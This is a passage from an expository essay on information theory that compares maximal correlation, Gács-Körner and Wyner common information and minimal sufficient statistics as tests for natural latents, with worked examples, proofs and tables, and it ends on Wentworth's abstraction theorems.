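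For the noisy copy in case B, the matrix has 0.9 on the diagonal and 0.1 elsewhere, and its singular values are 1 and 0.8. For a bit with 1% replacement noise, the second singular value is 0.99. For the Gaussian pair, the singular values are the powers of |ρ|, so the maximal correlation is |ρ|. In case A, the singular value 1 appears twice, once for each component of the graph, so the maximal correlation is 1.

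Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1975 that a non-constant common part exists only if the maximal correlation is 1. If f1(X1) always equals f2(X2) and is not constant, the two functions (with numbers as labels) have a correlation of 1. The Gaussian pair therefore has no non-constant common part, since its maximal correlation is |ρ|, which is below 1. For variables with finitely many values the converse also holds, because some pair of functions achieves the maximum, and functions with a correlation of 1 are equal after rescaling.

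Maximal correlation doesn't measure how much the observables share. If both observers can detect an event that happens once in a thousand rounds, and nothing else connects their data, then the maximal correlation is 1 although C_GK is only 0.011 bits.

### Longer records

A sender can use an error-correcting code over many uses of a noisy channel to transmit at a positive rate, with a probability of error as small as desired. Many observations might similarly help two observers agree. Suppose we draw n independent pairs from the joint distribution, Alice sees all the X1 values, and Bob sees all the X2 values. Each computes a string from all their values, and they allow a small probability ε that the strings differ. How much entropy per pair can the strings have?

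Gács and Körner proved in 1973 that the highest achievable rate, as ε goes to zero, is C_GK. Alice and Bob can reach this rate without errors by listing the common part of each pair. Longer records and a tolerance for rare errors don't raise the rate. For the noisy copy the rate is zero, although n pairs have 0.531n bits of mutual information.

The order of the limits matters when entropy measures the rate, as in the formulation that Yu and Tan present. With ε fixed at 1%, Alice can choose a set of records with a total probability of 1%, write out her record in full if it falls in the set, and otherwise write "blank". Bob always writes "blank". They disagree at most 1% of the time, and Alice's string has an entropy of about 0.01 bits per pair in case B, but the two strings share no useful information. Gács and Körner's original formulation rules this out by measuring the rate with the number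 of possible strings and requiring them to be almost equally likely. The theorem then holds for every ε between 0 and 1.

Gács and Körner's proof relies on deep results about ergodic processes. In *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem*, Laszlo Csirmaz works with the set of triples (I(X1;Z|X2), I(X2;Z|X1), I(X1;X2|Z)) for all possible variables Z. The first two terms are the stochastic redundancy errors of Z and the third is its mediation error, so the proof is in effect about natural latents.

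If Alice and Bob can extract a string Z at a rate of R bits per pair, and each record leaves at most nε bits of uncertainty about Z, then Z is a latent over the two records with redundancy errors of at most nε. Its mediation error is at most n(I(X1;X2) − R + 2ε), because conditioning on Z removes the dependence that Z accounts for.

Because the pairs are independent, any latent over n pairs yields a latent over a single pair whose three errors are each at most 1/n of the original ones. Its two redundancy errors are therefore at most ε each, and its mediation error is at most I(X1;X2) − R + 2ε. As ε goes to zero, these latents have a limit with zero redundancy errors and a mediation error of at most I(X1;X2) − R. But by the double Markov property, a latent with zero redundancy errors has a mediation error of at least I(X1;X2) − C_GK, so R can't exceed C_GK.

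### Agreeing on one fair bit

Witsenhausen showed that Alice and Bob can't reliably agree on even a single bit extracted from a million pairs, which a rate of zero alone does not rule out. If each computes a fair bit from their own observations, the two bits disagree with probability at least (1−ρ)/2, where ρ is the maximal correlation.

To see why, write each bit as +1 or −1. The average of their product is the probability of agreement minus the probability of disagreement, or 1 − 2Pr(disagree). Since the bits are fair, this average is also their correlation, which is at most ρ, so Pr(disagree) is at least (1−ρ)/2. For bits that are 1 with probabilities p and q, Drach and colleagues give the general bound, 2√(p(1−p)q(1−q))·(1−ρ). It goes to zero for bits that are almost constant, since two people can easily agree on something that rarely varies.

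The bound is powerful because independent repetitions don't change the maximal correlation, even though mutual information adds up over them. *On the Role of Shared Randomness in Simultaneous Communication* (2015) gives a one-line proof. The matrix for two independent pairs is the tensor product of their separate matrices, so its singular values are the products of one singular value from each. The largest product is 1 × 1, and the next largest is 1 times the larger of the two maximal correlations.

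If Alice and Bob each compute a fair bit from their records of the noisy copy, the two bits must therefore disagree at least 10% of the time, however long the records are. They can achieve 10% by each outputting the first bit of their record, so no other scheme does better. A theorem in *Deterministic Randomness Extraction from Generalized and Distributed Santha-Vazirani Sources* (2014) states that, in general, observers of independent repetitions can extract a common random bit if and only if the maximal correlation is 1.

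In other cases the bound can be unattainable, because the functions with the highest correlation may take many values and a bit takes only two. Witsenhausen also found a scheme that works for any source, which *Decidability of Non-Interactive Simulation of Joint Distributions* (2016) describes. Alice and Bob each add up their best-correlated function over many pairs, giving two nearly Gaussian totals with correlation ρ, and each reports the sign of their total. The signs differ with probability arccos(ρ)/π. At ρ = 0.9 this is 14.4%, against a lower bound of 5%.

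| Observables | Mutual information (bits) | C_GK (bits) | Maximal correlation | Lower bound on disagreement | Disagreement under a simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 (report V) |
| Case B | 0.531 | 0 | 0.8 | 10% | 10% (report the bit) |
| Bit with 1% replacement | 0.955 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.5% | 0.5% (report the bit) |
| Case C, correlation 0.9 | 1.198 | 0 | 0.9 | 5% | 14.4% (report the sign) |
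| Case D, 1,000 flips per run | 3.9 | 0 | 0.998 | 0.1% | 1.8% (report the majority) |

### Repeated evidence about one cause

More data does help in case D, where the two observers see separate runs of n flips of the same coin. C_GK is zero for every n, but the maximal correlation between the runs is n/(n+2), which rises from 1/3 for single flips to 0.998 for runs of a thousand.

The value follows from a calculation in *Gibbs Sampling, Exponential Families and Orthogonal Polynomials* (Diaconis, Khare and Saloff-Coste, 2008). The paper studies a random process that starts with a number of heads, draws a bias from its distribution given that number, and flips a coin with that bias n times to get a new number of heads. The new number is related to the old one exactly as the second run's number of heads is to the first's. The paper finds all the eigenvalues of the process, of which the largest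 is 1 and the next is n/(n+2). Because the process is symmetric between the old and new numbers, this second eigenvalue is the maximal correlation. The functions that achieve it are the two numbers of heads.

Witsenhausen's lower bound for two fair bits is then 1/(n+2), which goes to zero as the runs get longer. Carol's medians don't reach this bound, but their probability of disagreeing also goes to zero. Two runs have different majorities with probability about 1/√(πn), which is 1.8% for a thousand flips and 0.06% for a million.

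This is consistent with the 1973 theorem, which applies only to independent pairs. Flips of one coin are independent only given its bias, and each flip adds evidence about that bias. Suppose instead that each pair of flips, one for Alice and one for Bob, uses a new coin with its own random bias. The pairs are now independent, and each has a maximal correlation of 1/3. If Alice and Bob each compute a fair bit from their flips, the two bits will disagree at least a third of the time, however many flips they have.

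The random walk between the observables shows the same difference. In case A the walk never leaves its component, so it preserves V. In case B each step keeps 80% of the correlation with the starting point, so only about a tenth is left after ten steps. In case D the graph is connected, but the walk crosses it slowly. Diaconis and colleagues prove that it takes on the order of n steps to lose its dependence on its starting point. They measure this by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For runs of 100 flips, a walk that starts from 100 heads is still more than 0.185 from its long-run distribution after 50 steps, but less than 0.02 from it after 200.

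## Wyner common information, or the simplest full explanation

For most pairs of observables the largest redund is a constant. Mediators have the opposite problem, because they can contain any amount of detail that has nothing to do with the dependence. The natural counterpart to the largest redund is therefore the least complex mediator. Wyner (1975), in *The common information of two dependent random variables*, defined the common information of X1 and X2 as the least information about them that an exact mediator M can carry:

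C_W = min I(X1,X2;M), over all M with I(X1;X2|M) = 0

The definition counts only what M says about the observables, so unrelated noise adds nothing.

In the box example, Alice's coin and Bob's hidden state are both mediators, but Alice's coin has 0.742 bits of information about the two tosses, while Bob's hidden state has 1 bit. The calculation for the noisy copy below implies that no exact mediator for the two tosses has less than 0.742 bits.

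### Why a full explanation costs at least the mutual information

The chain rule splits the information in M into what it says about X1 and what it adds about X2:

I(X1,X2;M) = I(X1;M) + I(X2;M|X1)

If M is an exact mediator, X2 says nothing more about X1 once M is known, so I(X1;M) = I(X1;M,X2). Applying the chain rule to the right-hand side gives

I(X1;M) = I(X1;X2) + I(X1;M|X2)

Putting the two together,

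I(X1,X2;M) = I(X1;X2) + I(M;X1|X2) + I(M;X2|X1)

The last two terms are the stochastic redundancy errors of M. They can't be negative, so C_W is at least the mutual information. The excess, C_W − I(X1;X2), is the smallest total redundancy error that any exact mediator can have. C_W equals the mutual information when some exact mediator has no redundancy error. The next section turns this condition into a test.

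Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran (2011) derive the same formula in *Assisted Common Information*. In their setup, two observers each see one of two long records, and a genie who sees both sends each observer a message. The observers must then compute a common variable that explains all the dependence between the records. The minimum total length of the two messages is C_W − I(X1;X2) bits per pair.

### The noisy copy

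In case B, X1 and X2 are fair bits that differ 10% of the time. Let M be another fair bit, and let X1 and X2 each differ from M with probability a, independently of each other, so that M is an exact mediator. X1 and X2 then differ when exactly one of them differs from M, which has probability 2a(1−a). Setting this to 0.1 gives a = (1−√0.8)/2, or about 0.053.

The complexity of this explanation is the information that M has about the observables. The observables agree 90% of the time, and M then matches them with probability 0.997, so its remaining uncertainty is 0.030 bits. When they disagree, M is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its uncertainty is a full bit. The average uncertainty is 0.9 × 0.030 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.127 bits, so M has 1 − 0.127 = 0.873 bits of information about the observables. This is about 1.6 times their mutual information of 0.531 bits. The excess of 0.342 bits is the sum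 of the two redundancy errors, one for each observable, of 0.171 bits each.

Wyner proved that no exact mediator does better, and a short argument shows why. For any exact mediator, let u be the probability that X1 is 0 minus the probability that it is 1, given the mediator's value, and let v be the same for X2. Because the observables are independent given the mediator, the average of uv is the probability that they agree minus the probability that they disagree, which is 0.8. Since (u² + v²)/2 is never less than uv, its average is also at least 0.8.

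The entropy of a bit is a decreasing and strictly concave function of u². The entropies of X1 and X2 given the mediator therefore add up to at most twice the entropy at u² = 0.8, or 2 × 0.298 = 0.596 bits. The joint entropy of X1 and X2 is 1.469 bits, so the mediator must have at least 1.469 − 0.596 = 0.873 bits of information about them. Equality requires u = v = ±√0.8 for every value of the mediator, so any mediator that has exactly 0.873 bits of information about them is Wyner's M, apart from relabelling and unrelated noise.

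For a general disagreement rate p, the same argument gives

C_W = 1 + h(p) − 2h(a), with a = (1−√(1−2p))/2

where h(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The two tosses from the box disagree 18% of the time, which makes a exactly 0.1. Alice's coin, which lands on its less likely side 10% of the time, is therefore Wyner's optimal latent. For the bit with 1% replacement noise, which cut C_GK from 1 bit to zero, C_W falls only from 1 to 0.995.

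### Other pairs, including Gaussian ones

Few other cases have exact solutions. Sula and Gastpar (2019), in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case*, explain that the problem is difficult because the set of exact mediators is not convex, so a blend of two mediators may not be a mediator. A search that improves a mediator step by step can therefore stop at one that isn't the best. Yu and Tan numerically checked a formula in Wyner's paper that expresses C_W as a maximum over minima, and found it to be wrong.

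Wyner common information has a known formula when X1 is a fair bit and X2 is a copy of X1 that is blank with probability p. Yu and Tan give C_W as 1 bit when p is at most one half, and as the binary entropy h(p) when p is larger. At p = 0.5 the mutual information is only half a bit, but a full explanation takes at least one bit, and X1 is a mediator that achieves this minimum.

For the Gaussian pair in case C, with positive correlation ρ, let M be a standard normal variable and let

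X1 = √ρ M + √(1−ρ) N1 and X2 = √ρ M + √(1−ρ) N2

where N1 and N2 are independent standard normal noise. Each observable has variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. The average of X1 and X2 contains everything they say about M. In that average the part due to M has variance ρ and the noise has variance (1−ρ)/2, so the information is ½ log₂(1 + 2ρ/(1−ρ)), which simplifies to

C_W = ½ log₂((1+ρ)/(1−ρ))

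Xu, Liu and Chen first obtained this value, and Sula and Gastpar gave a different proof that no latent, Gaussian or not, improves on it. At ρ = 0.8, C_W is 1.585 bits and the mutual information is 0.737 bits. The excess is log₂(1+ρ), here 0.848 bits. As ρ approaches 1, both quantities grow without limit, but the excess approaches 1 bit, or half a bit on each side. At ρ ≈ 0.866, the mutual information is 1 bit, as in case A, but C_W is 1.9 bits, compared with 1 bit in case A.

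Case D is similar. The coin's bias is an exact mediator with a stochastic redundancy error of about half a bit on each side. By the identity above, the bias has about 3.9 + 1.0 = 4.9 bits of information about two runs of a thousand flips. This is an upper bound on C_W, since some other mediator might have less.

| Observables | C_GK (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | C_W (bits) | A mediator with this complexity |
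|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 1 | 1 | 1 | V |
| Two tosses from the box | 0 | 0.320 | 0.742 | Which coin it was |
| Case B | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 | A fair bit that each observable copies with 5.3% errors |
| Bit with 1% replacement | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 | A fair bit with 0.25% errors |
| Copy with blanks, p = 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | X1 |
| Case C, correlation 0.8 | 0 | 0.737 | 1.585 | A Gaussian variable |
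| Case D, 1,000 flips per run | 0 | 3.9 | between 3.9 and 4.9 | The bias has 4.9 |

### One common message and two private ones

Wyner's definition grew out of the delivery problem described earlier, in which a sender has one common channel to both receivers and a private channel to each. Gray and Wyner (1974), in *Source Coding for a Simple Network*, worked out which combinations of rates suffice. Apart from limiting cases, a common rate R0 and private rates R1 and R2 are enough when some latent M satisfies

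R0 ≥ I(X1,X2;M), R1 ≥ H(X1|M), R2 ≥ H(X2|M)

The common message describes M, and each private message supplies what M leaves uncertain. M can be any latent here, whether or not it mediates. If the sender uses the smallest rates that M allows, the total is

R0 + R1 + R2 = H(X1,X2) + I(X1;X2|M)

The sender needs at least H(X1,X2) bits per pair even if the receivers work together, and it exceeds this minimum by exactly the mediation error of M. Gray and Wyner call the set of rates with no excess the Pangloss plane, after the "best of all possible worlds". Sending everything on the common channel reaches this plane, and so does sending X1 there and the rest of X2 privately. C_W is the smallest common rate on the plane. In case B, C_W is 0.873 bits per pair, and the sender uses another 0.298 on each private channel, for a total of 1.469, which would rise if the common rate were any lower.

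C_GK appears in the same network under a different restriction. With the same M, the first receiver gets

R0 + R1 = H(X1) + I(M;X2|X1)

This exceeds the H(X1) bits that the receiver needs, and the excess is one of the stochastic redundancy errors of M. The other error is the second receiver's excess. If neither receiver is allowed to get more than it needs, both errors must be zero, and the largest common rate is C_GK. Yu and Tan credit this result to Ahlswede and Körner. In case B that rate is zero, so the sender has to use one bit on each private channel, for a total of 2 bits per pair instead of 1.469.

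The three errors of a stochastic natural latent are thus three kinds of waste in one coding network. The mediation error is what the sender transmits beyond the minimum, and each redundancy error is what one receiver gets beyond its minimum. *The Lossy Common Information of Correlated Sources* (Viswanatha, Akyol and Rose, 2014) traces the best tradeoffs between the total sent and the total received, and the resulting curve passes through both Wyner's point and Gács and Körner's. Wyner also proposed a relaxed measure that tolerates a limited mediation error, which is close to asking how good an approximate natural latent can be.

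### Shared randomness for two separate generators

The other operational meaning concerns generating correlated data. Suppose two separate machines must print n values each, one of X1 and the other of X2, so that the resulting pairs look like n independent draws from the joint distribution. Each machine has unlimited private randomness, and both receive the same string of random bits. Without that string, their outputs would be independent. Wyner proved that, for large n, the machines need C_W shared bits per pair.

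He measured how closely the records match the target by relative entropy, the average logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the machines produce to the target probabilities. He required the relative entropy per pair to approach zero. Yu and Tan report that the answer is the same if the total relative entropy or the total variation distance must approach zero instead.

In case B, the shared string can simply supply n values of Wyner's fair bit M, which each machine copies with its own 5.3% error rate. This uses 1 shared bit per pair, more than the 0.873 that is enough by Wyner's theorem. To get down to about 0.873, the engineers choose about 2^(0.873n) strings of n bits at random beforehand and give both machines the list. The shared randomness then only has to pick a string from the list, and the machines add their errors as before. Each string leads to about 2^(0.596n) likely pairs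 of records, and about 2^(1.469n) pairs are likely under the target distribution, so a list slightly longer than 2^(0.873n) is enough to cover them evenly.

A shorter string can't work, because whatever the machines print, their records are independent given the shared string, so the string is an exact mediator between them. Its length in bits must be at least the information it carries about the records, which for n independent pairs is at least n times C_W.

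The equivalence depends on allowing a small discrepancy. Kumar, Li and El Gamal asked how much shared randomness the machines need if the distribution must be exactly right. Vellambi and Kliewer (2016) proved in *Sufficient Conditions for the Equality of Exact and Wyner Common Information* that the answer is still C_W for several families of observables, including the copy with blanks. Yu and Tan showed that the noisy copy can require more than C_W.

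### The simplest explanation need not be inside the others

The simplest full explanation need not be part of every other one. So where no natural latent exists, Alice can't find the least complex mediator and rely on Bob having it too. In Case B, suppose Alice uses Wyner's M and Bob uses X1. X1 is an exact mediator with 1 bit of information about the data, only 0.127 bits more than M, but it leaves 0.298 bits of uncertainty about M.

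About 0.127 bits of this uncertainty are unavoidable, because M contains noise that even both observables together don't reveal. The other 0.171 bits are information about X2 that Alice's latent has and Bob's lacks. Describing M more carefully, or ignoring its noise, wouldn't make it a function of Bob's latent.

The simplest mediator need not be contained in every other mediator. The information that all mediators share may be only a small part of each, and often they share none. For exact mediators, this shared information is the common part, which is constant in case B.

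A minimal mediator, which every other mediator determines, is also the least complex, because a function of a mediator can't have more information about the data than the mediator does. The converse is false, since Alice's M is the least complex mediator but X1, which is also a mediator, doesn't determine it. Wentworth and Lorell's translatability theorem implies that some mediator must fail to determine M, because M is not a redund.

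So even if my latent is the simplest that explains everything, it doesn't follow that your latent contains mine. C_W guarantees that any exact mediator Bob uses in case B has at least 0.873 bits of information about the observables, but this number implies nothing about the mediator's content. The theorem on mediators and redunds adds a weak guarantee about content. With a deterministic redundancy error of 0.298 on each side, at most 0.596 of M's 1 bit of entropy remains given any exact mediator.

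### When both agents choose the simplest

Bob could have chosen a simpler latent than X1. If both agents instead choose a least complex mediator, whether their latents match depends on the distribution.

Vellambi and Kliewer study a "noisy typewriter", which prints either the typed letter or the next one in a circular alphabet. Suppose the alphabet has three letters, the typed letter X1 is uniform over them, and the printed letter X2 is equally likely to be X1 or the next letter. X1 and X2 are independent given any value of an exact mediator, so every letter still possible for X1 must be able to occur with every letter still possible for X2. Any two typed letters have only one possible printed letter in common, so a mediator value that leaves more than one option for X1 must fix X2. Each value therefore fixes X1 or X2 and leaves at most two options for the other.

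The uncertainty about the pair given the mediator is therefore at most 1 bit. The pair has six equally likely values, or log₂ 6 bits of entropy, so C_W is at least log₂ 6 − 1 = log₂ 3, about 1.585 bits. X1 and X2 each achieve this minimum. If Alice chooses X1 and Bob chooses X2, both have a simplest full explanation, but each latent leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the other. The distribution gives no reason to prefer either, since it is unchanged if we reverse the order of the alphabet and swap the two observables.

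In case B, by contrast, both agents must arrive at Wyner's fair bit, because no other mediator reaches 0.873 bits. Their models match, but their latents may take different values, because neither model specifies how its noise relates to the other's. If each agent draws a value of M separately from its distribution given the observables, the two values differ one time in 18, and each leaves about 0.31 bits of uncertainty about the other.

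Even this much agreement depends on how the agents measure complexity. X1 and Wyner's M both have 1 bit of entropy, so an agent who measured complexity by a latent's whole entropy, including noise, would have no reason to prefer M to X1.

If an exact natural latent Λ exists, minimising complexity leads both agents to it. Every exact mediator determines Λ, and Λ itself explains the dependence, so a least complex mediator contains no information about the data beyond Λ. In case A, every least complex mediator consists of V and possibly noise that is independent of the observables given V.

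## Minimal sufficient statistics and the test for an exact natural latent

Each observable is an exact mediator, but much of its information may be irrelevant to the other observable. In case A, X1 = (V,U1) is a mediator, and so is V alone, without the private bit U1. Removing everything irrelevant to X2 from X1 leaves X1's minimal sufficient statistic for X2, and X2 has a corresponding statistic for X1. An exact natural latent exists if and only if each of these two statistics determines the other.

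### Grouping values that give the same prediction

Two values of X1 belong to the same group if they imply the same probability distribution for X2. The minimal sufficient statistic S1 is the label of the group that contains X1. In case A, the values (0,0) and (0,1) both imply that X2 is (0,0) or (0,1) with equal probability, so they form one group. The values (1,0) and (1,1) form the other group, so S1 is V. S2 is defined the same way with X1 and X2 swapped, and in case A it is also V.

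S1 is a mediator, because within a group the exact value of X1 makes no difference to the distribution of X2. It is also the coarsest mediator that X1 determines. If f(X1) is a mediator, then p(x2|x1) depends on x1 only through f(x1), so values with the same f belong to the same group, and S1 is a function of f(X1). Mediators that X1 does not determine can carry less information about the observables. In case B, S1 is X1 itself and carries 1 bit, while Wyner's noisy latent carries 0.873 bits.

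The common part W is a function of S1. Two values of X1 with the same S1 can occur with the same values of X2, so they lie in the same component of the graph that defines W. By the same argument, W is a function of S2.

Because S1 is a mediator, it keeps all the information that X1 has about X2, so I(S1;X2) = I(X1;X2). It is less obvious that one can replace both observables at once, as James, Mahoney and Crutchfield (2017) proved in *Trimming the Independent Fat*. Their proof tracks every region of a Venn-like diagram of four variables, but a shorter argument also works. S1 is a function of X1, so I(S1;X2|S2) is at most I(X1;X2|S2), which is zero. Once S2 is known, the rest of X2 therefore adds nothing about S1, and

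I(S1;S2) = I(S1;X2) = I(X1;X2)

The two statistics can still differ in entropy. When X1 is the fair bit and X2 is the copy that is blank half the time, each value of X1 implies a different distribution for X2, and each of the three values of X2 (0, 1 and blank) implies a different distribution for X1. So S1 is X1, with 1 bit of entropy, and S2 is X2, with 1.5 bits, although their mutual information is only half a bit.

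### Estimating a parameter and predicting data

Statisticians usually define sufficiency with respect to a parameter. A statistic is sufficient if the distribution of the data given the statistic is the same for every value of the parameter. R. A. Fisher introduced the idea in the 1920s, and *KPD is a weak obstruction* quotes his criterion that a statistic should "summarise the whole of the relevant information supplied by the sample". Cosma Shalizi's online notebook *Sufficient Statistics* distinguishes this parametric sufficiency from predictive sufficiency, where the statistic predicts future observations as well as the whole record does. S1 is sufficient in the predictive sense, with X2 as the thing to predict.

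In case D the two senses give the same statistic. Whatever the coin's bias, all runs with the same number of heads are equally likely, so the order of the flips provides no information about the bias. The order is also useless for predicting the second run, because the two runs are independent given the bias. S1 is therefore the number of heads in the first run, and S2 is the number in the second. A run of a thousand flips has about 726 bits of entropy. Its number of heads has only about 10, but retains all 3.9 bits of information that the run has about the other run.

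The two senses can also differ. In case A, if the parameter is the pair (V,U1), only the whole of X1 is sufficient for it, but V alone is sufficient for predicting X2.

Neither kind of sufficiency implies that the other observable determines the statistic. The number of heads in Alice's run is the ideal summary of her data, but Bob can't compute it from his run.

Predictive sufficiency is central to computational mechanics, a theory of how processes store information. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2001) defines the causal states of a process by grouping histories that give the same distribution over futures. If X1 is the entire past and X2 the entire future, the causal states are the values of S1. James and colleagues also use reverse-time causal states, the values of S2, which group futures that give the same distribution over pasts.

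For example, consider a process that prints 0 or 1 with equal probability after a 0, and always prints 0 after a 1. Only the last symbol matters for predicting the future, so S1 is the last symbol. Likewise, S2 is the next symbol. The past and future are infinitely long, but their mutual information equals that between two adjacent symbols, which is 0.252 bits. The last symbol has 0.918 bits of entropy, so an ideal predictor has to store more than three times as much information as the past and future share.

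### The test

An exact natural latent exists if and only if S1 and S2 determine each other. In that case, they are one variable with different labels, and that variable is the latent.

Suppose first that S2 determines S1. Then S1 is a function of X2 as well as of X1, which makes it a redund. Since S1 is always a mediator, it is an exact natural latent.

Conversely, suppose that Λ is an exact natural latent. Then Λ is a mediator that X1 determines. S1 is the coarsest such mediator, so it is a function of Λ. Λ is also a function of S1, because Λ is a redund and a mediator determines every redund. Λ and S1 are therefore the same up to relabelling. The same argument with X2 shows that Λ and S2 are the same up to relabelling, so S1 and S2 determine each other.

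The first half of the proof assumed only that S2 determines S1, so checking one direction is enough. Wang and colleagues prove that H(S1|S2) = 0 and H(S2|S1) = 0 are each equivalent to the whole condition. Wentworth and Lorell describe the same situation as a deterministic constraint f1(X1) = f2(X2), given which the observables are independent. If such a constraint exists, it is S1 = S2, so the test also gives a way to find it.

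| Observables | S1 | S2 | H(S1\|S2) in bits | Exact natural latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | V | V | 0 | V |
| Case B | X1 | X2 | 0.469 | none |
| Copy with blanks, p = 0.5 | X1 | X2 | 0.5 | none |
| Case C | X1 | X2 | infinite | none |
| Case D, 1,000 flips per run | heads in first run | heads in second run | 6.1 | none |
| Past and future of the 0–1 process | last symbol | next symbol | 0.667 | none |
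| Case E, X1 and X2 only | a constant | a constant | 0 | a constant |

Case B fails because X2 has distribution (0.9, 0.1) given X1 = 0 and (0.1, 0.9) given X1 = 1. These differ, so S1 must keep all of X1, and X2 doesn't determine X1. In case C, the distribution of X2 given X1 = x is normal with mean ρx, so each value of X1 forms its own group. S1 must again keep all of X1, and X2 doesn't determine X1 unless the correlation is perfect.

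The first two bits of case E pass the test trivially because they are independent, so there is no dependence for a latent to explain. The result changes if X2 and X3 are treated as one observable, which determines X1 because any two of the bits determine the third. S1 is then X1, and S2 is the exclusive-or of X2 and X3. These are equal, so X1 is an exact natural latent.

The test needs the true probabilities. With frequencies from a finite sample, even case A would almost certainly fail it, because the estimated distributions of X2 given (0,0) and (0,1) would differ slightly, which would split the groups.

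### Where the three quantities meet

The three measures of what two observables share always come in the same order:

C_GK ≤ I(X1;X2) ≤ C_W

Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran show that the first gap is the smallest mediation error of any latent with zero stochastic redundancy errors. The second gap is the smallest total redundancy error of any exact mediator.

If one gap is zero, so is the other. If C_W equals the mutual information, some latent has no mediation error and no stochastic redundancy error. The smallest mediation error of a perfectly redundant latent is then zero, so C_GK also equals the mutual information. Conversely, if C_GK equals the mutual information, the common part W is a mediator with H(W) = I(X1;X2) bits of information about the observables, so C_W is at most the mutual information.

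The following conditions are therefore equivalent:

- An exact natural latent exists.
- S1 and S2 determine each other.
- C_GK = I(X1;X2).
- C_W = I(X1;X2).

The argument also shows that randomness doesn't help in the exact case. If all three stochastic errors are zero for some latent, however noisy, then W is an exact natural latent in the deterministic sense.

*Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) says that a common core Q "perfectly resolves" two variables when I(X1;X2|Q) = 0 and H(Q|X1) = H(Q|X2) = 0. These conditions define an exact natural latent, and the paper appeared eight years before Wentworth and Lorell's first essay. Other papers need only the equality of common information and mutual information. *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017), for example, notes that its theorems stay the same under either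 Wyner's or Gács and Körner's common information, since they depend only on whether it equals the mutual information.

Wang and colleagues apply the condition to a problem in cryptography. Alice and Bob want to generate X1 and X2 with a given joint distribution, so that Alice receives only X1 and Bob only X2. They can talk over a perfect channel and will follow the protocol, but neither may learn more about the other's value than their own value reveals. If an exact natural latent exists, Alice can draw its value at random and announce it, and each can then privately draw their own observable given that value. The announcement reveals nothing extra, because each can compute the latent from their own result. If no exact natural latent exists, they can't generate the pair securely by conversation alone. For the noisy copy in case B, they would need some other resource, such as a channel that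 delivers one of Alice's two bits to Bob without telling her which.

### Blocks in the probability table

The condition is visible in the joint probability table, if its rows and columns are in a suitable order. The example of the two players who had to write matching symbols has this table:

| | X2 = 0 | X2 = 1 | X2 = 2 | X2 = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X1 = 0** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **X1 = 1** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
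| **X1 = 2** | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| **X1 = 3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The table splits into three blocks, one for each value of the common part W, with zeros everywhere else. An exact natural latent exists if and only if X1 and X2 are independent inside every block, so that each nonzero entry is

p(x1,x2) = p(w) p(x1|w) p(x2|w)

This holds when the rows within each block are multiples of one another, as they are here. Rows 0 and 1 give the same distribution for X2, so S1 merges them and has the same three values as W.

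In the modified version, the first two rows begin (3/16, 1/16) and (1/16, 3/16). The blocks, and therefore W, are unchanged, but these two rows are no longer proportional. S1 now takes different values at X1 = 0 and X1 = 1, and S2 leaves 0.406 bits of uncertainty about S1, so the test fails.

### Computing common information from the statistics

James and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that replacing observables by their sufficient statistics leaves every kind of common information unchanged. Xu and Zheng (2025) proved this for two finite observables and the two main kinds in *Separable Computation of Information Measures*. If s(X1) and t(X2) are sufficient statistics, minimal or not, then

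C_GK(X1,X2) = C_GK(s(X1),t(X2)) and C_W(X1,X2) = C_W(s(X1),t(X2))

For minimal statistics, the first equation holds because the common part is a function of both S1 and S2. For the second, any exact mediator M can be replaced by a new latent M′, drawn from the distribution of M given the two statistics instead of the full observables. Xu and Zheng show that M′ is still an exact mediator, and that its information about the observables is smaller than M's by exactly I(M;X1,X2|s(X1),t(X2)). A least complex mediator therefore can't contain any detail that the statistics leave out.

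This makes some calculations much smaller. In case D, the table for two runs of a thousand flips has 2^1000 rows and as many columns, but the table for the two head counts has 1,001 of each. C_W is the same for both tables and must lie between 3.9 and 4.9 bits.

Xu and Zheng's intended application is machine learning, where a neural network would first learn features of high-dimensional data and a second program would then estimate the common information from them. Their theorems assume exactly sufficient features, which a trained network is unlikely to provide. A small error could greatly reduce C_GK. If the features give the same label to one rare value from each of two blocks, those blocks merge, and C_GK can fall to zero. C_W is less sensitive to such errors because it is continuous.

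They also relate both statistics to the singular values of the matrix that gives the maximal correlation. Each singular value has an associated function of X1. The functions with singular values above 0 together form a minimal sufficient statistic, and those with a singular value of 1 determine the common part. An exact natural latent therefore exists if and only if no singular value lies strictly between 0 and 1. The singular values are 1, 1, 0 and 0 in case A, and 1 and 0.8 in case B. They are 1, 1, 1 and 0 for the table above, and 1, 1, 1 and 0.5 for its modified version.

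### Sufficient statistics in Wentworth's earlier theory

Before natural latents, John Wentworth's work on abstraction relied mainly on sufficient statistics. He wanted to explain why different minds should arrive at the same high-level concepts, and proposed that a good abstraction keeps the information about one part of a system that is relevant to distant parts. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed this work in *Natural Abstractions* and formalised two of its theorems.

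The first is the telephone theorem. Let Y0 be one part of a system and Y1, Y2, ... successive layers around it, so that information about Y0 can reach a layer only through the layers before it. The mutual information I(Y0;Yn) can't rise from one layer to the next or fall below zero, so it approaches a limit. The loss at each step, I(Y0;Yn|Yn+1), therefore shrinks towards zero. As it does, the distribution of Y0 given Yn, which is the minimal sufficient statistic of Yn for Y0, becomes almost the same as the distribution of Y0 given Yn+1. Far enough out, whatever information about Y0 survives is therefore approximately a redund between neighbouring layers.

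The second theorem concerns the size of summaries. Bernard Koopman, Edwin Pitman and Georges Darmois independently proved the original version in the 1930s. Suppose someone draws n independent values from a distribution with unknown parameter θ. The theorem says that a sufficient statistic whose dimension stays fixed as n grows exists if and only if the distribution belongs to an exponential family, meaning that it has the form

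p(x|θ) = h(x) exp(f(θ)·g(x)) / Z(θ)

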